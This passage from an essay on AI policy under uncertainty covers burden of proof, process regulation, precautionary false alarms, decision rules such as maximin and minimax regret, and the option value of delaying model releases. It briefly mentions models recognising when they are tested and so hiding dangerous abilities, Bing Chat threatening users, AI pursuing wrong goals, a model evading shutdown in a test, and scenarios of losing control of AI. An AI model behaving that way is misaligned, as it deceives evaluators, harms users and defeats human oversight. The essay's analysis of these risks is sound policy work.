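Their own report illustrates the problem. It draws on evidence published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May 2026, METR's time horizon at 80% success had reached 3.1 hours. The two measures aren't identical, but a rule based on the half-hour figure would already have been badly out of date.

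More testing doesn't always produce clearer evidence. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, so a test might miss a dangerous ability. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In effect, these companies took on part of the burden of proof, since they acted without anyone having shown that the models were dangerous. But they decided for themselves which safeguards were enough.

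### Regulating to produce evidence

The dilemma looks different if a government can get evidence sooner. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a very high standard of evidence can prevent people from ever gathering it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to share what makes them look bad. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court.

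Teige (2026) points out in *AI Warnings Demand Public Control* that when METR estimated in November 2026 how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said that publishing this evidence could help others speed up their own development. That may be a good reason, but the public then had to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

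Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for evidence with earlier ones. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. In 2024 members of Congress objected to a California AI safety bill partly because it emphasised hypothetical risks, and the governor vetoed it, asking for an evidence-based approach. A well-known article in favour of evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to AI or technology companies.

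Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems (for example, by banning a release), from process regulation, which governs how they go about it (for example, by making them register a model or report accidents). They accept that poor understanding of the risks can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these help people understand the risks. They list 15 goals for process regulation, including independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had met nine of these goals fully and five partly, while the United Kingdom and the United States had each fully met only one, a government institute for AI safety.

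The tobacco comparison is the weaker half of Casper and colleagues' case. They chose episodes in which the people asking for more evidence turned out to be wrong. People who correctly oppose a false alarm also ask for more evidence, so you can't tell from the request alone whether the danger is real. Undisclosed company ties are a reason to check an argument closely, but they don't make it false.

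A stronger reply is that the evidence would be lopsided. Nearly all 15 goals concern dangers, safeguards and accidents. Reports on a model's uses after release might record some benefits, but no one would have to measure what people lose when a company holds a model back. After a few years, a government could have a lot of evidence about harms from AI and almost none about losses from restricting it. Some process rules could also work as substantive ones. A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, but the developer of an open-weight model often can't, so a strict monitoring requirement might amount to a ban on publishing weights.

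Some worry that reporting will lead to tighter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that officials would tighten them only if the new information persuaded them. That is a fair answer if the information covers both sides, so the proposal should add a sixteenth goal of measuring the losses from delay. The proposal also has unusually broad appeal. Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose most restrictions on releases, describe transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground. But process rules can only postpone the question of who bears the burden of proof, because the reports may be inconclusive too. Reporting rules also can't provide clear evidence of a danger in time if the first such evidence is the catastrophe itself.

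### Counting false alarms

If regulators have usually erred in one direction, that might be a reason to lean in the other. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a collection of cases in which governments had ignored early warnings. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions but received none they considered suitable. For the second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), two researchers looked for such examples themselves.

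In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had described as overregulation. They counted a case as a false positive only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later research gave "high confidence" (at least 67% on the scale they used) that the risk did not exist. For each case, they looked first at reviews by international bodies, then national reviews, then individual studies.

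| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Scientists have not settled the question | 32 |
| No government regulated the activity | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk raised another | 6 |
| False positive | 4 |

The four false positives were all American. Regulators required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, were reluctant to approve food irradiation, and encouraged farmers to plant extra maize against a crop disease that did little damage when it returned. The most harmful was the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign. After a new strain infected twelve soldiers and killed one of them, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the campaign because of a possible link to a rare nerve disease. By then they knew of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The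 flu epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are rare compared with missed warnings, and that fear of false positives should not prevent justified precautions. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the study for calling many highly uncertain risks real. For example, the researchers treated as fact some of the worst-case assumptions that regulators often make about chemicals as a precaution. The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, objected on the Cambridge Network website that the confidence ratings were subjective and that Hansen and Tickner had listed genetically modified crops as an unsettled question.

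The count also puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that regulators overreacted, because it does not treat unsettled cases as false positives. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be unnecessary regulation, the total would rise from 4 to 36, or from 5% of the 88 cases to 41%. The count also leaves out false alarms that did not lead to government action. For example, it excludes the episode in which parents in Britain refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because of an unfounded fear of autism, since no government restricted the vaccine.

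### A missed warning and two costly precautions

Leaded petrol shows what can happen when the burden of proof falls on the public. In 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to tetraethyl lead, a new fuel additive. At a government conference the next year, some health experts warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison people in cities. Robert Kehoe, an industry scientist, replied that companies would stop selling the fuel if anyone showed that it actually endangered the public. A government committee did a short study, found no good grounds for a ban and recommended more research. The industry paid for most of that research for about the next forty years.

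The United States began phasing out leaded petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had harmful levels of lead in their blood as young children. Kehoe's standard might have been defensible if independent researchers had been looking for the danger. The leaded petrol case is the best historical support for the proposal to regulate for evidence first.

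Precautions have gone wrong as well. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption software, fearing that criminals and foreign enemies would use it to hide their messages. It also proposed giving itself a way into private communications and, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay recounts, opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and policy changes eventually undid most of the controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Some of the damage outlasted the rules, because companies had built deliberately weakened encryption into products for export. Many websites still supported it in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could exploit it.

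After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its remaining nuclear reactors and replaced most of their output with fossil fuels. The economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi found that electricity prices rose, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths in Japan's largest cities between 2011 and 2014, more than the accident had caused. To judge the shutdown, though, we would have to compare those deaths with the harm the reactors might have done if they had kept running, which nobody knows.

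Neither of these precautions would clearly count as a false positive under Hansen and Tickner's definition. Criminals do use encryption, and reactors do sometimes fail, so both risks were real. Critics of the two policies say that their drawbacks outweighed their benefits, which the review was not designed to measure. The review could therefore find very few false alarms even if governments' precautions against real dangers were often not worth taking.

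### Why the record gives no base rate for AI

A base rate for AI would be the share of warnings about comparable technologies that proved correct. These collections can't provide one because their editors chose cases for how they turned out or for what critics said about them. The first volume's editors were looking for missed warnings, and the 88 cases come from people who were trying to show that regulators overreact. Any difference between the two totals therefore reflects the editors' searches more than regulators' behavior.

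Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* has a better starting point. It takes 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 60s, about technologies as different as contraceptive pills and nuclear tests, and uses decades of hindsight to look for early signs that separate true warnings from false ones. But even a complete list of past warnings would have important limitations. If a precaution prevents the harm, the warning may look false afterwards. Most of the cases also involve foods, drugs and chemicals, whose effects researchers can study in animals or in groups of exposed people. Researchers have no similar way to study a loss of control over AI systems that don't exist yet. Counting cases also gives every error equal weight, although one irreversible catastrophe could outweigh hundreds of unnecessary labels on sweeteners.

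AI's own record is not much more helpful. A comment on Astral Codex Ten describes a popular argument that people feared models trained with $10^{23}$ calculations, then models trained with $10^{24}$, and were wrong both times. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before breaking apart on its tenth launch in 1986. The earlier successes had made it easier for engineers to neglect safety warnings.

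A run of safe releases can raise or lower the estimated risk of the next one, depending on where the danger comes from. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at one of ten levels of capability, each equally likely, and each release moves up one level. The first release has a 10% chance of reaching the dangerous level. After five safe releases, the chance for the next one is 20%, because only five candidates remain. Suppose instead that every release carries the same unknown chance of disaster, and that every value of this chance was equally plausible at the start. Five safe releases then lower the estimate for the next one from 50% to about 14%.

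## How can a government choose without reliable probabilities?

Even a clear burden of proof doesn't determine which measure a government should adopt. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when people dispute the probabilities or have none. These rules often lead to different choices, and a small example helps explain why.

### An invented choice

Suppose a company has trained a powerful model. The government can let the company publish the weights (open release), limit access to selected users, or ban the model. The model will turn out to be either safe or dangerous. The payoffs below are invented and scaled so that open release of a safe model is worth 100.

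| Option | If the model is safe | If the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | 100 | −1,000 |
| Selected users | 80 | −300 |
| Ban | −150 | −200 |

The ban has a bad outcome even if the model is safe, because society loses the model's benefits, pays for enforcement and drives away researchers. It also doesn't prevent all the harm from a dangerous model, since someone else may build a similar one.

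The government should first drop any dominated option, meaning one that some other option matches or beats whatever happens. No option here is dominated. If the ban's −200 were −350, selected users would beat it in both columns, and the government could drop the ban. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report that nearly all researchers agree on this step. Choosing among the remaining options is harder because there are several reasonable rules for doing so and no single best one.

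### Expected value

To find an option's expected value, multiply each payoff by its probability and add the results. If $p$ is the probability that the model is dangerous, the three options are worth

$$\text{open release} = 100(1-p) - 1000p = 100 - 1100p$$

$$\text{selected users} = 80(1-p) - 300p = 80 - 380p$$

$$\text{ban} = -150(1-p) - 200p = -150 - 50p$$

Open release is best when $p$ is below about 2.8%, the point where $720p = 20$ and release to selected users is worth the same. Release to selected users is best from there to about 70%, where $330p = 230$ and it is worth the same as the ban. The ban is best above that.

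The government doesn't need an exact probability to use this rule. An adviser who estimates 5% and one who estimates 50% should both recommend release to selected users. An adviser who estimates 1% should recommend open release.

The thresholds, like the burden of proof, depend on the payoffs. If the loss from openly releasing a dangerous model were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the lower threshold would fall from 2.8% to 0.2%. Two people who seem to disagree about the probability of a disaster may therefore disagree about how bad it would be.

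Treating every possibility as equally likely doesn't help, because the answer depends on how people divide up the possibilities, as with the alien starship. In the table, this method gives a 50% chance of danger, so the selected-users option is best. If an official splits "dangerous" into cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, with the same payoffs for each, the chance rises to 75% and the ban is best. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this way of assigning probabilities essentially arbitrary.

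### A range of probabilities

A government could instead keep the whole range of its advisers' estimates. Suppose they run from 0.1% to 12%, about as far apart as the sceptics and the more worried AI experts were on extinction by 2100. (Those estimates weren't about a single model, so the example borrows only the width of the disagreement.) The expected values at the two ends are:

| Option | At 0.1% | At 12% |
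|---|---|---|
| Open release | 98.9 | −32.0 |
| Selected users | 79.6 | 34.4 |
| Ban | −150.1 | −156.0 |

The ban is worse than limiting access to selected users at every probability in the range, so the government can reject it without deciding which adviser is right. Sunstein gives a similar example in which a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say where in that range the benefits will fall, but the rule is worth adopting because even the lowest figure exceeds the cost.

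The range isn't enough to choose between open release and selected users, because open release is better at one end and worse at the other. The government needs another rule. It could judge each option by its lowest expected value in the range, which is −32.0 for open release and 34.4 for selected users. Under this rule, it would choose selected users.

This rule in effect uses only the most pessimistic estimate. All three options do worse as danger becomes more likely, so each has its lowest value at 12%, and the 0.1% estimate has no effect. Adding a single adviser who said 71% would change the answer to a ban. Whoever decides which experts count as credible could therefore decide the policy.

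Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, prefers a rule that takes a weighted average of the best and worst values. In the example, an official who gives the worst value a weight above about 23% chooses release to selected users, and one who gives it less chooses open release. The evidence doesn't determine the right weight. Farber sees an advantage in making officials choose it openly, where legislators and journalists can question it, rather than leaving it inside a technical model.

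*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for giving the worst value extra weight. People may want to assume unfavourable probabilities when they can't pin the probabilities down, or they may care more about bad outcomes even when they know the odds. Experiments suggest that people do behave in the first way. Most would rather bet on an urn with half red and half blue balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they have to bet on. That is inconsistent if they know the second urn contains only red and blue balls. Farber thinks such caution can be sensible outside the laboratory, because when two models of a situation disagree completely, the truth may be something that neither includes.

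### Maximin and minimax regret

Under maximin, a government chooses the option whose worst payoff is least bad, without using probabilities. The worst payoffs are −1,000 for open release, −300 for release to selected users and −200 for the ban, so it would choose the ban. It would still choose the ban if the open release of a safe model had a payoff of 100,000 instead of 100.

Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities either, but it counts missed benefits. An option's regret is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in the same situation. If the model is safe, the best payoff is 100, so the ban has a regret of 250. If the model is dangerous, the best payoff is −200, so open release has a regret of 800.

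| Option | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Selected users | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Ban | 250 | 0 | 250 |

Limiting access to selected users has the smallest maximum regret, so a government following the minimax regret rule chooses that option. People sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, but the two agree only in special cases, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026).

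Under minimax regret, someone can change the result by proposing an option they know will lose, which is a weakness of the rule. Suppose an official proposes a fourth option, a crash programme of national defences, with a payoff of −400 if the model is safe and 0 if it is dangerous. Its largest regret is 500, so the government would not choose it. But it raises the best payoff for a dangerous model from −200 to 0, which raises the largest regret of selected users to 300. The ban's largest regret stays at 250, so the government now chooses the ban.

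Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applied minimax regret to the more realistic problem of how an AI company should divide its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. The company must commit to fixed shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. In Gan's model, the company loses little by committing early unless safety research also makes models more capable. This finding, like any from minimax regret, covers only the possibilities tested.

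### When the restriction is the disaster

The example has so far assumed that restricting a safe model is harmful but not catastrophic. A third possibility is that the model is safe and society urgently needs it, perhaps to stop a pandemic. In that case, open release has a value of 100, release to selected users −100 and the ban −1,200. These figures are also invented.

The worst payoffs are now −1,000 for open release, −300 for release to selected users and −1,200 for the ban, so the maximin choice is now release to selected users instead of the ban. The table compares all four rules before and after the change, using a 5% probability for the third possibility where a rule needs one.

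| Rule | Safe or dangerous only | With the third possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Open release below 2.8%, ban above 70%, selected users between | Open release below 4.0%, ban above 83%, selected users between |
| Lowest expected value, with danger at 0.1% to 12% | Selected users | Selected users |
| Maximin | Ban | Selected users |
| Minimax regret | Selected users | Selected users |

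A rule such as "never do anything that might cause a catastrophe" would do worse than any of these. It would forbid open release because the model might be dangerous, and forbid the ban because society might need the model. If −300 also counted as a catastrophe, the rule would forbid release to selected users as well. Sunstein made this objection in the Cato Institute's magazine to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which he called "the paralyzing principle". *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) gives the example of research on new pathogens, which might help stop the next pandemic or cause it.

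In reply, Read argues that precaution means comparing the dangers on every side. Someone who never leaves home for fear of traffic isn't being cautious, because they will ruin their health. This is a good answer to the charge of paralysis. Maximin doesn't forbid every option either, since it can still rank a worst case of −300 above one of −1,200. But comparing dangers requires judging how large they are, which is already part of a cost-benefit analysis.

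The example also shows how much maximin depends on which disasters people think of. A supporter of open release could imagine a pandemic so severe that restricting the model to selected users looked terrible too, and an opponent could imagine a worse cyberattack. Both sides need some way to exclude far-fetched scenarios. According to Hopster, scholars who disagree about almost everything else about the precautionary principle seem to agree that the threat must be a realistic possibility.

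### Conditions for using maximin

The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in a theory of justice, thought it made sense only in special circumstances. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned Rawls's conditions into a limited version of the precautionary principle, which Sunstein discusses at length. Gardiner would follow maximin when

1. the people choosing have no reliable probabilities;
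2. they care little about any gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
3. the other options could end in outcomes they can hardly accept.

He also requires the threat to be realistic. In one of his examples, option A leads either to $100 or to being shot, and option B leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, B is the sensible choice, since an extra $50 isn't worth the chance of being shot.

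Sunstein points out that the second condition may make the principle trivial. A society should obviously remove a possible catastrophe if it can do so at almost no cost, but governments rarely argue about such cases. Without that condition, maximin can be ruinous. A society facing hundreds of possible catastrophes of unknown probability might spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for ordinary dangers that are almost certain to occur.

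Sunstein (2020) had earlier called the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, while allowing exceptions, in *Maximin*. In his later article, he suggests asking how much worse one worst case is than the other, and how much a regulator gives up by choosing caution. Maximin makes most sense when the worst cases differ greatly, the possible gains are fairly similar, and the regulator doesn't have to give up an enormous amount. People can often answer these questions without probabilities if they can say roughly how much better or worse each outcome is.

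For AI, the first condition is partly met. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing among 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years. But he thinks complete ignorance of the probabilities is rare, and governments can usually find at least a range. They can count incidents in which a model's hacking skills were misused, for example. Gardiner's third condition is met if the danger is extinction or something close to it.

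Whether the second condition is met depends on the restriction. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. A ban would sacrifice those gains, but a short delay wouldn't. In the invented two-column table, moving from open release to selected users gives up 20 if the model is safe and saves 700 if it is dangerous. Moving from selected users to a ban gives up another 230 if the model is safe and saves only another 100 if it is dangerous. Sunstein's conditions therefore support the first step but not the second, although maximin alone would justify both.

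It is less clear whether the threat is realistic enough for the precautionary principle to apply. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that enough leading AI experts are worried to meet this condition. Ethics Unwrapped, a site at the University of Texas, doubts that there is enough scientific knowledge to apply the principle. The number of worried experts is weak evidence, because survey results depend so much on who answers. A demonstration, such as a model evading shutdown in a test, would be better evidence, though it wouldn't provide a probability.

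Gardiner's own examples are a reason to apply his conditions with caution. He thought climate change and genetically modified crops both met them, but Sunstein remarks that the crop example now looks badly out of date. Restricting the crops also risked depriving the very poor of a cheap source of food, so the potential gains from growing them were never small.

### The maximin argument for regulating AI

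In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Tokson (2024) answers Narayanan and Kapoor with maximin, the rule of choosing the policy with the best worst case. Tokson argues that governments should follow this rule for AI because its future is uncertain and the possible harm is enormous. Governments have long acted on climate change and pandemics without exact probabilities, Tokson adds, and they shouldn't ignore a catastrophe that most experts consider a real possibility.

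Tokson also argues that experts can estimate the probability. They can look at tasks where AI already outperforms people, cases where AI systems have pursued the wrong goal, and species that humans have driven to extinction, then multiply the chances of the separate steps. Tokson cites a survey in which a majority of AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. (The median in the 2023 survey mentioned earlier was 5%, so the choice of survey or question matters.)

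These two arguments don't fit together well. If 10% is a usable estimate, a government can calculate expected values and doesn't need maximin. In the invented table, those values are −10 for open release, 42 for selected users and −155 for the ban. Without a usable estimate, the government may need maximin, but maximin leads to the ban. Tokson supports a much weaker measure, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers, and calls it a small step in the right direction. Expected value, or Sunstein's milder conditions, would be a better basis for such a measure.

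### The argument for putting numbers on everything

Phillips-Robins, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, rejects both the precautionary principle and the idea of deep uncertainty. People who say that nobody can put a probability on a terrorist attack in the New York subway tomorrow still take the train to work, so they must think an attack very unlikely. Likewise, officials who refuse to name a probability still have to choose a policy, since doing nothing is also a choice. In this view, every policy relies on a hidden estimate, so officials should state it and try to improve it.

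In the invented table, a government that chooses the selected-users option is acting as if the chance of danger were between 2.8% and 70%, a range so wide that the choice reveals little. It doesn't follow that the government has a particular number in mind, or that it should act on one if pressed to name it. Sunstein makes a similar point about his two Labradors, whose reactions to cars and strange noises imply probabilities even though the dogs don't know the actual odds.

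Phillips-Robins also describes a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of an undiscovered long-term danger. Maximin would rule out the drug, which seems absurd. Gardiner wouldn't use maximin in this case because the probability is given, but the example is an objection to using maximin everywhere.

Another of Phillips-Robins's objections is more serious for AI. No policy against pandemics removes the possibility of the worst pandemic, so maximin can't rank the policies. Similarly, AI might cause extinction after an open release, a limited release or even a ban, because someone could break the ban. If extinction (−1,000) is the worst payoff of all three options, they tie under maximin. To break the tie, a government has to judge which option makes extinction least likely. It may be able to do this without exact numbers, but it can no longer ignore probabilities.

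Phillips-Robins therefore recommends that officials estimate costs and benefits in numbers, then make a case in words that doesn't depend on the calculation. One reason for the second step is that extreme events are often far more common than people would expect from typical ones. Between 1871 and 2021, for example, the largest monthly rise in American share prices was about 50%. If price changes had followed a bell curve, the largest would have been around 16%. When extreme losses are this common, the result of a calculation may depend almost entirely on how the analyst treats the worst cases. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under some assumptions, the expected loss from climate change becomes infinite. An analyst can avoid this by capping the loss at the value of human survival, but then the answer depends on the cap.

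### Pascal's wager and tiny probabilities

In the 17th century, the philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because any chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value and outweighs whatever they give up in this life. A common reply is that a different god might punish those same people forever. If infinite reward and infinite punishment are both possible, comparing expected values no longer gives an answer.

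Critics sometimes compare AI restrictions to this wager, since extinction is so bad that even a tiny chance of it might seem to justify anything. Phillips-Robins gives the example of particle accelerators. Some scientists suggested that an accelerator had a minute chance of creating a particle that would destroy the Earth. If placing a high enough value on human survival justified banning accelerators, anyone could stop any project by imagining a way it might kill everyone.

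If the cost of extinction is finite, a tiny chance of it can justify some precautions without justifying all of them. Phillips-Robins cites the legal scholar Richard Posner's minimum estimate of $600 trillion for that cost. At that figure, a $1 billion safety programme is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 600,000, while a $1 trillion ban has to lower it by at least 1 in 600. Some people use much higher figures because they count all the generations who would never live. If extinction is a thousand times worse than Posner's minimum, even the ban has to lower the chance by only 1 in 600,000.

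It is hard to justify a principle for ignoring tiny probabilities. Most people would accept a very slightly lower chance of success in return for saving many times more lives. If they make that trade repeatedly, they end up preferring an almost hopeless project with an enormous payoff, and it is difficult to say where they should have stopped. Phillips-Robins suggests that larger claims should seem less plausible. A programme that is said to save ten lives may well do so, but an estimate that it will save billions is probably mistaken. In some statistical models, this effect is strong enough that a larger claimed payoff lowers the expected value.

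The comparison with Pascal is unfair to most people who worry about AI. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe isn't relying on a tiny probability, and people routinely insure their homes against much less likely fires. The comparison does apply to anyone who concedes the chance may be one in a billion but says the stakes still justify a ban. Tiny chances can also favour releasing an AI model, because it might bring an extraordinary benefit. Sunstein calls such benefits "miracles" and treats them as the mirror image of worst cases.

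### Outcomes nobody has listed

All four rules start from a list of possibilities, and for AI that list may be incomplete. *Dark Speculation* (2025) contrasts frontier AI with new medical treatments, for which people often know what could go wrong and where to look for it.

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson (2021) describe the puzzle that people can't plan for a specific possibility that hasn't occurred to them, yet do seem to learn which kinds of situation tend to produce surprises. An engineer who builds an ordinary road bridge can be fairly confident that the list of possible failures is complete, while the developer of a new general-purpose technology has good reason to expect that something is missing.

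Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, propose a way to include these surprises in the list of possible cases. They add a "none of the above" case and give every case a weight between 0 and 1, according to how fully it belongs on the list. Unlike probabilities, the weights don't have to add up to 1. Nobody knows the payoffs in the extra case, but the government may be able to estimate limits on how much better one option would be than another.

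Suppose the government gives "safe" a weight of 0.99 and "dangerous" a weight of 0.01. Open release then leads selected users by

$$0.99 \times 20 - 0.01 \times 700 = 12.8$$

Now suppose that if something unlisted happened, release to selected users would be better than open release by between 200 and 900. Let $w$ be the weight on this extra case. The government should switch to selected users if $w$ is above 0.064 (where $200w > 12.8$) and stay with open release if $w$ is below about 0.014 (where $900w < 12.8$). Between those weights, the calculation doesn't determine which option is better.

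The calculation favours caution only on the assumption that a surprise would do more harm under open release. Dominitz and Manski trace this idea to the economists Grant and Quiggin, who defended precaution when one option is well understood and the other could bring mostly unpleasant surprises. If release to selected users might instead turn out 300 worse than open release when something unlisted happened, no weight would be high enough to guarantee that it was the better choice.

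The effects of a long ban on frontier AI aren't well understood either. Nobody can list the discoveries it would prevent, or say how countries that ignore it would use their lead. A few months of limited access is easier to undo than open release, so a government has some reason to prefer limited access even if it can't name the outcome it fears.

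## When is it better to wait and learn before releasing a model?

A company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, but if it keeps the model on its own servers this year, it can still publish the weights next year. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, working separately the same year, showed that when a choice is irreversible and people will know more later, putting it off has extra value because people can act on what they learn. Economists call this option value, or sometimes quasi-option value.

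Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the argument for an owner who can build on a piece of wild land now or later. At the start of the second period, the owner learns how much the land is worth built on ($D$) and how much it is worth wild ($N$). An owner who has waited can pick the better of the two, while one who has already built can't. The option value is

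$$E[\max(D, N)] - \max(E[D], E[N])$$

The first term is the land's average value to an owner who learns before choosing, and the second is its value to one who must choose knowing only the averages. The difference is never negative, since an owner can always ignore new information, and it doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk. But it is zero if the owner learns nothing, or if nothing they could learn would change the decision.

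### A one-year delay

Suppose, using invented figures, that publishing a model's weights brings benefits of 10 in the first year and 40 afterwards. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it does harm of 300.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 + 40 − 5% × 300 | 35 |
| Never publish | – | 0 |
| Wait a year for a perfect test | 95% × 40 | 38 |
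| Wait a year and learn nothing | 40 − 5% × 300 | 25 |

With a perfect test, the company publishes only if the model is safe. Learning raises the value of waiting from 25 to 38, so the option value is 13. Waiting also forfeits 10 in benefits, so the net gain over publishing at once, which is worth 35, is only 3. This net gain is the value of being allowed to postpone an investment. Fisher argued that this value is equivalent to option value, but here they differ. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the two in this way. A regulator who quoted 13 as the gain from a delay would be leaving out the 10 in lost benefits.

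Real tests miss things. Let $s$ be the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and assume for now that it never flags a safe one. Each dangerous model caught saves 260, the harm of 300 less the benefit of 40, and 5% of 260 is 13. Waiting is therefore worth

$$25 + 13s$$

This is more than 35 only if $s$ is above 10/13, or about 77%. Even a test that catches every dangerous model isn't worth a year's wait if it also blocks more than about 8% of safe ones.

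The 77% changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Share of dangerous models the test must catch |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| 10% chance of danger | 38% |
| 3% chance of danger | Even a perfect test isn't worth the wait |
| The test takes one month | 7% |
| Customers use the model on the company's servers meanwhile, for a benefit of 6 | 31% |

The last row applies only if the company can prevent serious harm while it controls the model. In that case, limited access makes waiting for a test much easier to justify, and a short test needs to find very little to justify the delay.

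A delay is justified only if people use it to learn or prepare. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, examines a policy of giving a model to selected defenders first, so that they can strengthen their systems before everyone else gets it. This works only if they finish before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. In Commey's illustrative case, where defenders need about five months on average and attackers about a year, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, it succeeds 11% of the time, and a longer head start hardly helps.

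Commey also points out that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get something similar. State hackers might steal the weights or use a foreign model, while volunteers who maintain free software may have to wait. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, permanently controlled access in 18%, and release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares aren't probabilities, and they depend on the range of assumptions tested. The share for controlled access rose to 32% with a wider range and fell to 8% with a narrower one.

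### When coming knowledge is a reason to go ahead

Expecting to know more soon can be a reason to be either more or less careful now. In 2000 the economists Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich studied the choice of how much of a possibly harmful product, such as fossil fuel, to consume while scientists work out how harmful the accumulated pollution is. People who expect an answer soon can consume more today, because they can cut back later if the news is bad. But they may also hold back, because bad news is easier to bear if less pollution has built up.

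For the kinds of preferences they examined, the second effect is stronger only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. Prudence here means how much more people set aside when the future becomes riskier, and risk aversion means how much they dislike the risk itself. In the formula economists most often use for attitudes to risk, the condition holds only if relative risk aversion is below 1, and many economists put it higher. Irreversibility shifts the balance back towards caution, because people can't plan to cut back later if cutting back is impossible.

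The prospect of better evidence next year can be a reason to release an AI model now on a company's own servers, where the company can still withdraw it, and to hold back its weights, which can't be recalled once released.

Waiting can also be dangerous in itself. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a leading company in the period after AI has automated its software engineering. Some of the danger comes from each month of running the models it already has, and some from each step to a stronger one. If the company pauses development, the second kind of danger stops but the first continues. The value of pausing for a month is

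$$mA - w$$

where $m$ is the safety knowledge gained in that month, $A$ is the danger still to come, and $w$ is the danger from running the current model for the month. If safety research achieves nothing, $m$ is zero and the pause only adds danger.

In Gan's main scenario, the chance of losing control of AI is 75% if the company develops at full speed for 18 months. A one-year pause at the start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety, lowers this to 15%. A pause that begins in about the last month makes things worse, because the current model is already dangerous and little of the danger still lies ahead. The best time to pause also depends on how well safety knowledge carries over to stronger models. If research becomes three times as productive over time, but half of what people learn early stops being useful, the best time to start is around month nine. This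 leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, only slightly below the 30% chance from starting at once. All these figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety.

### How fast should a risky technology spread?

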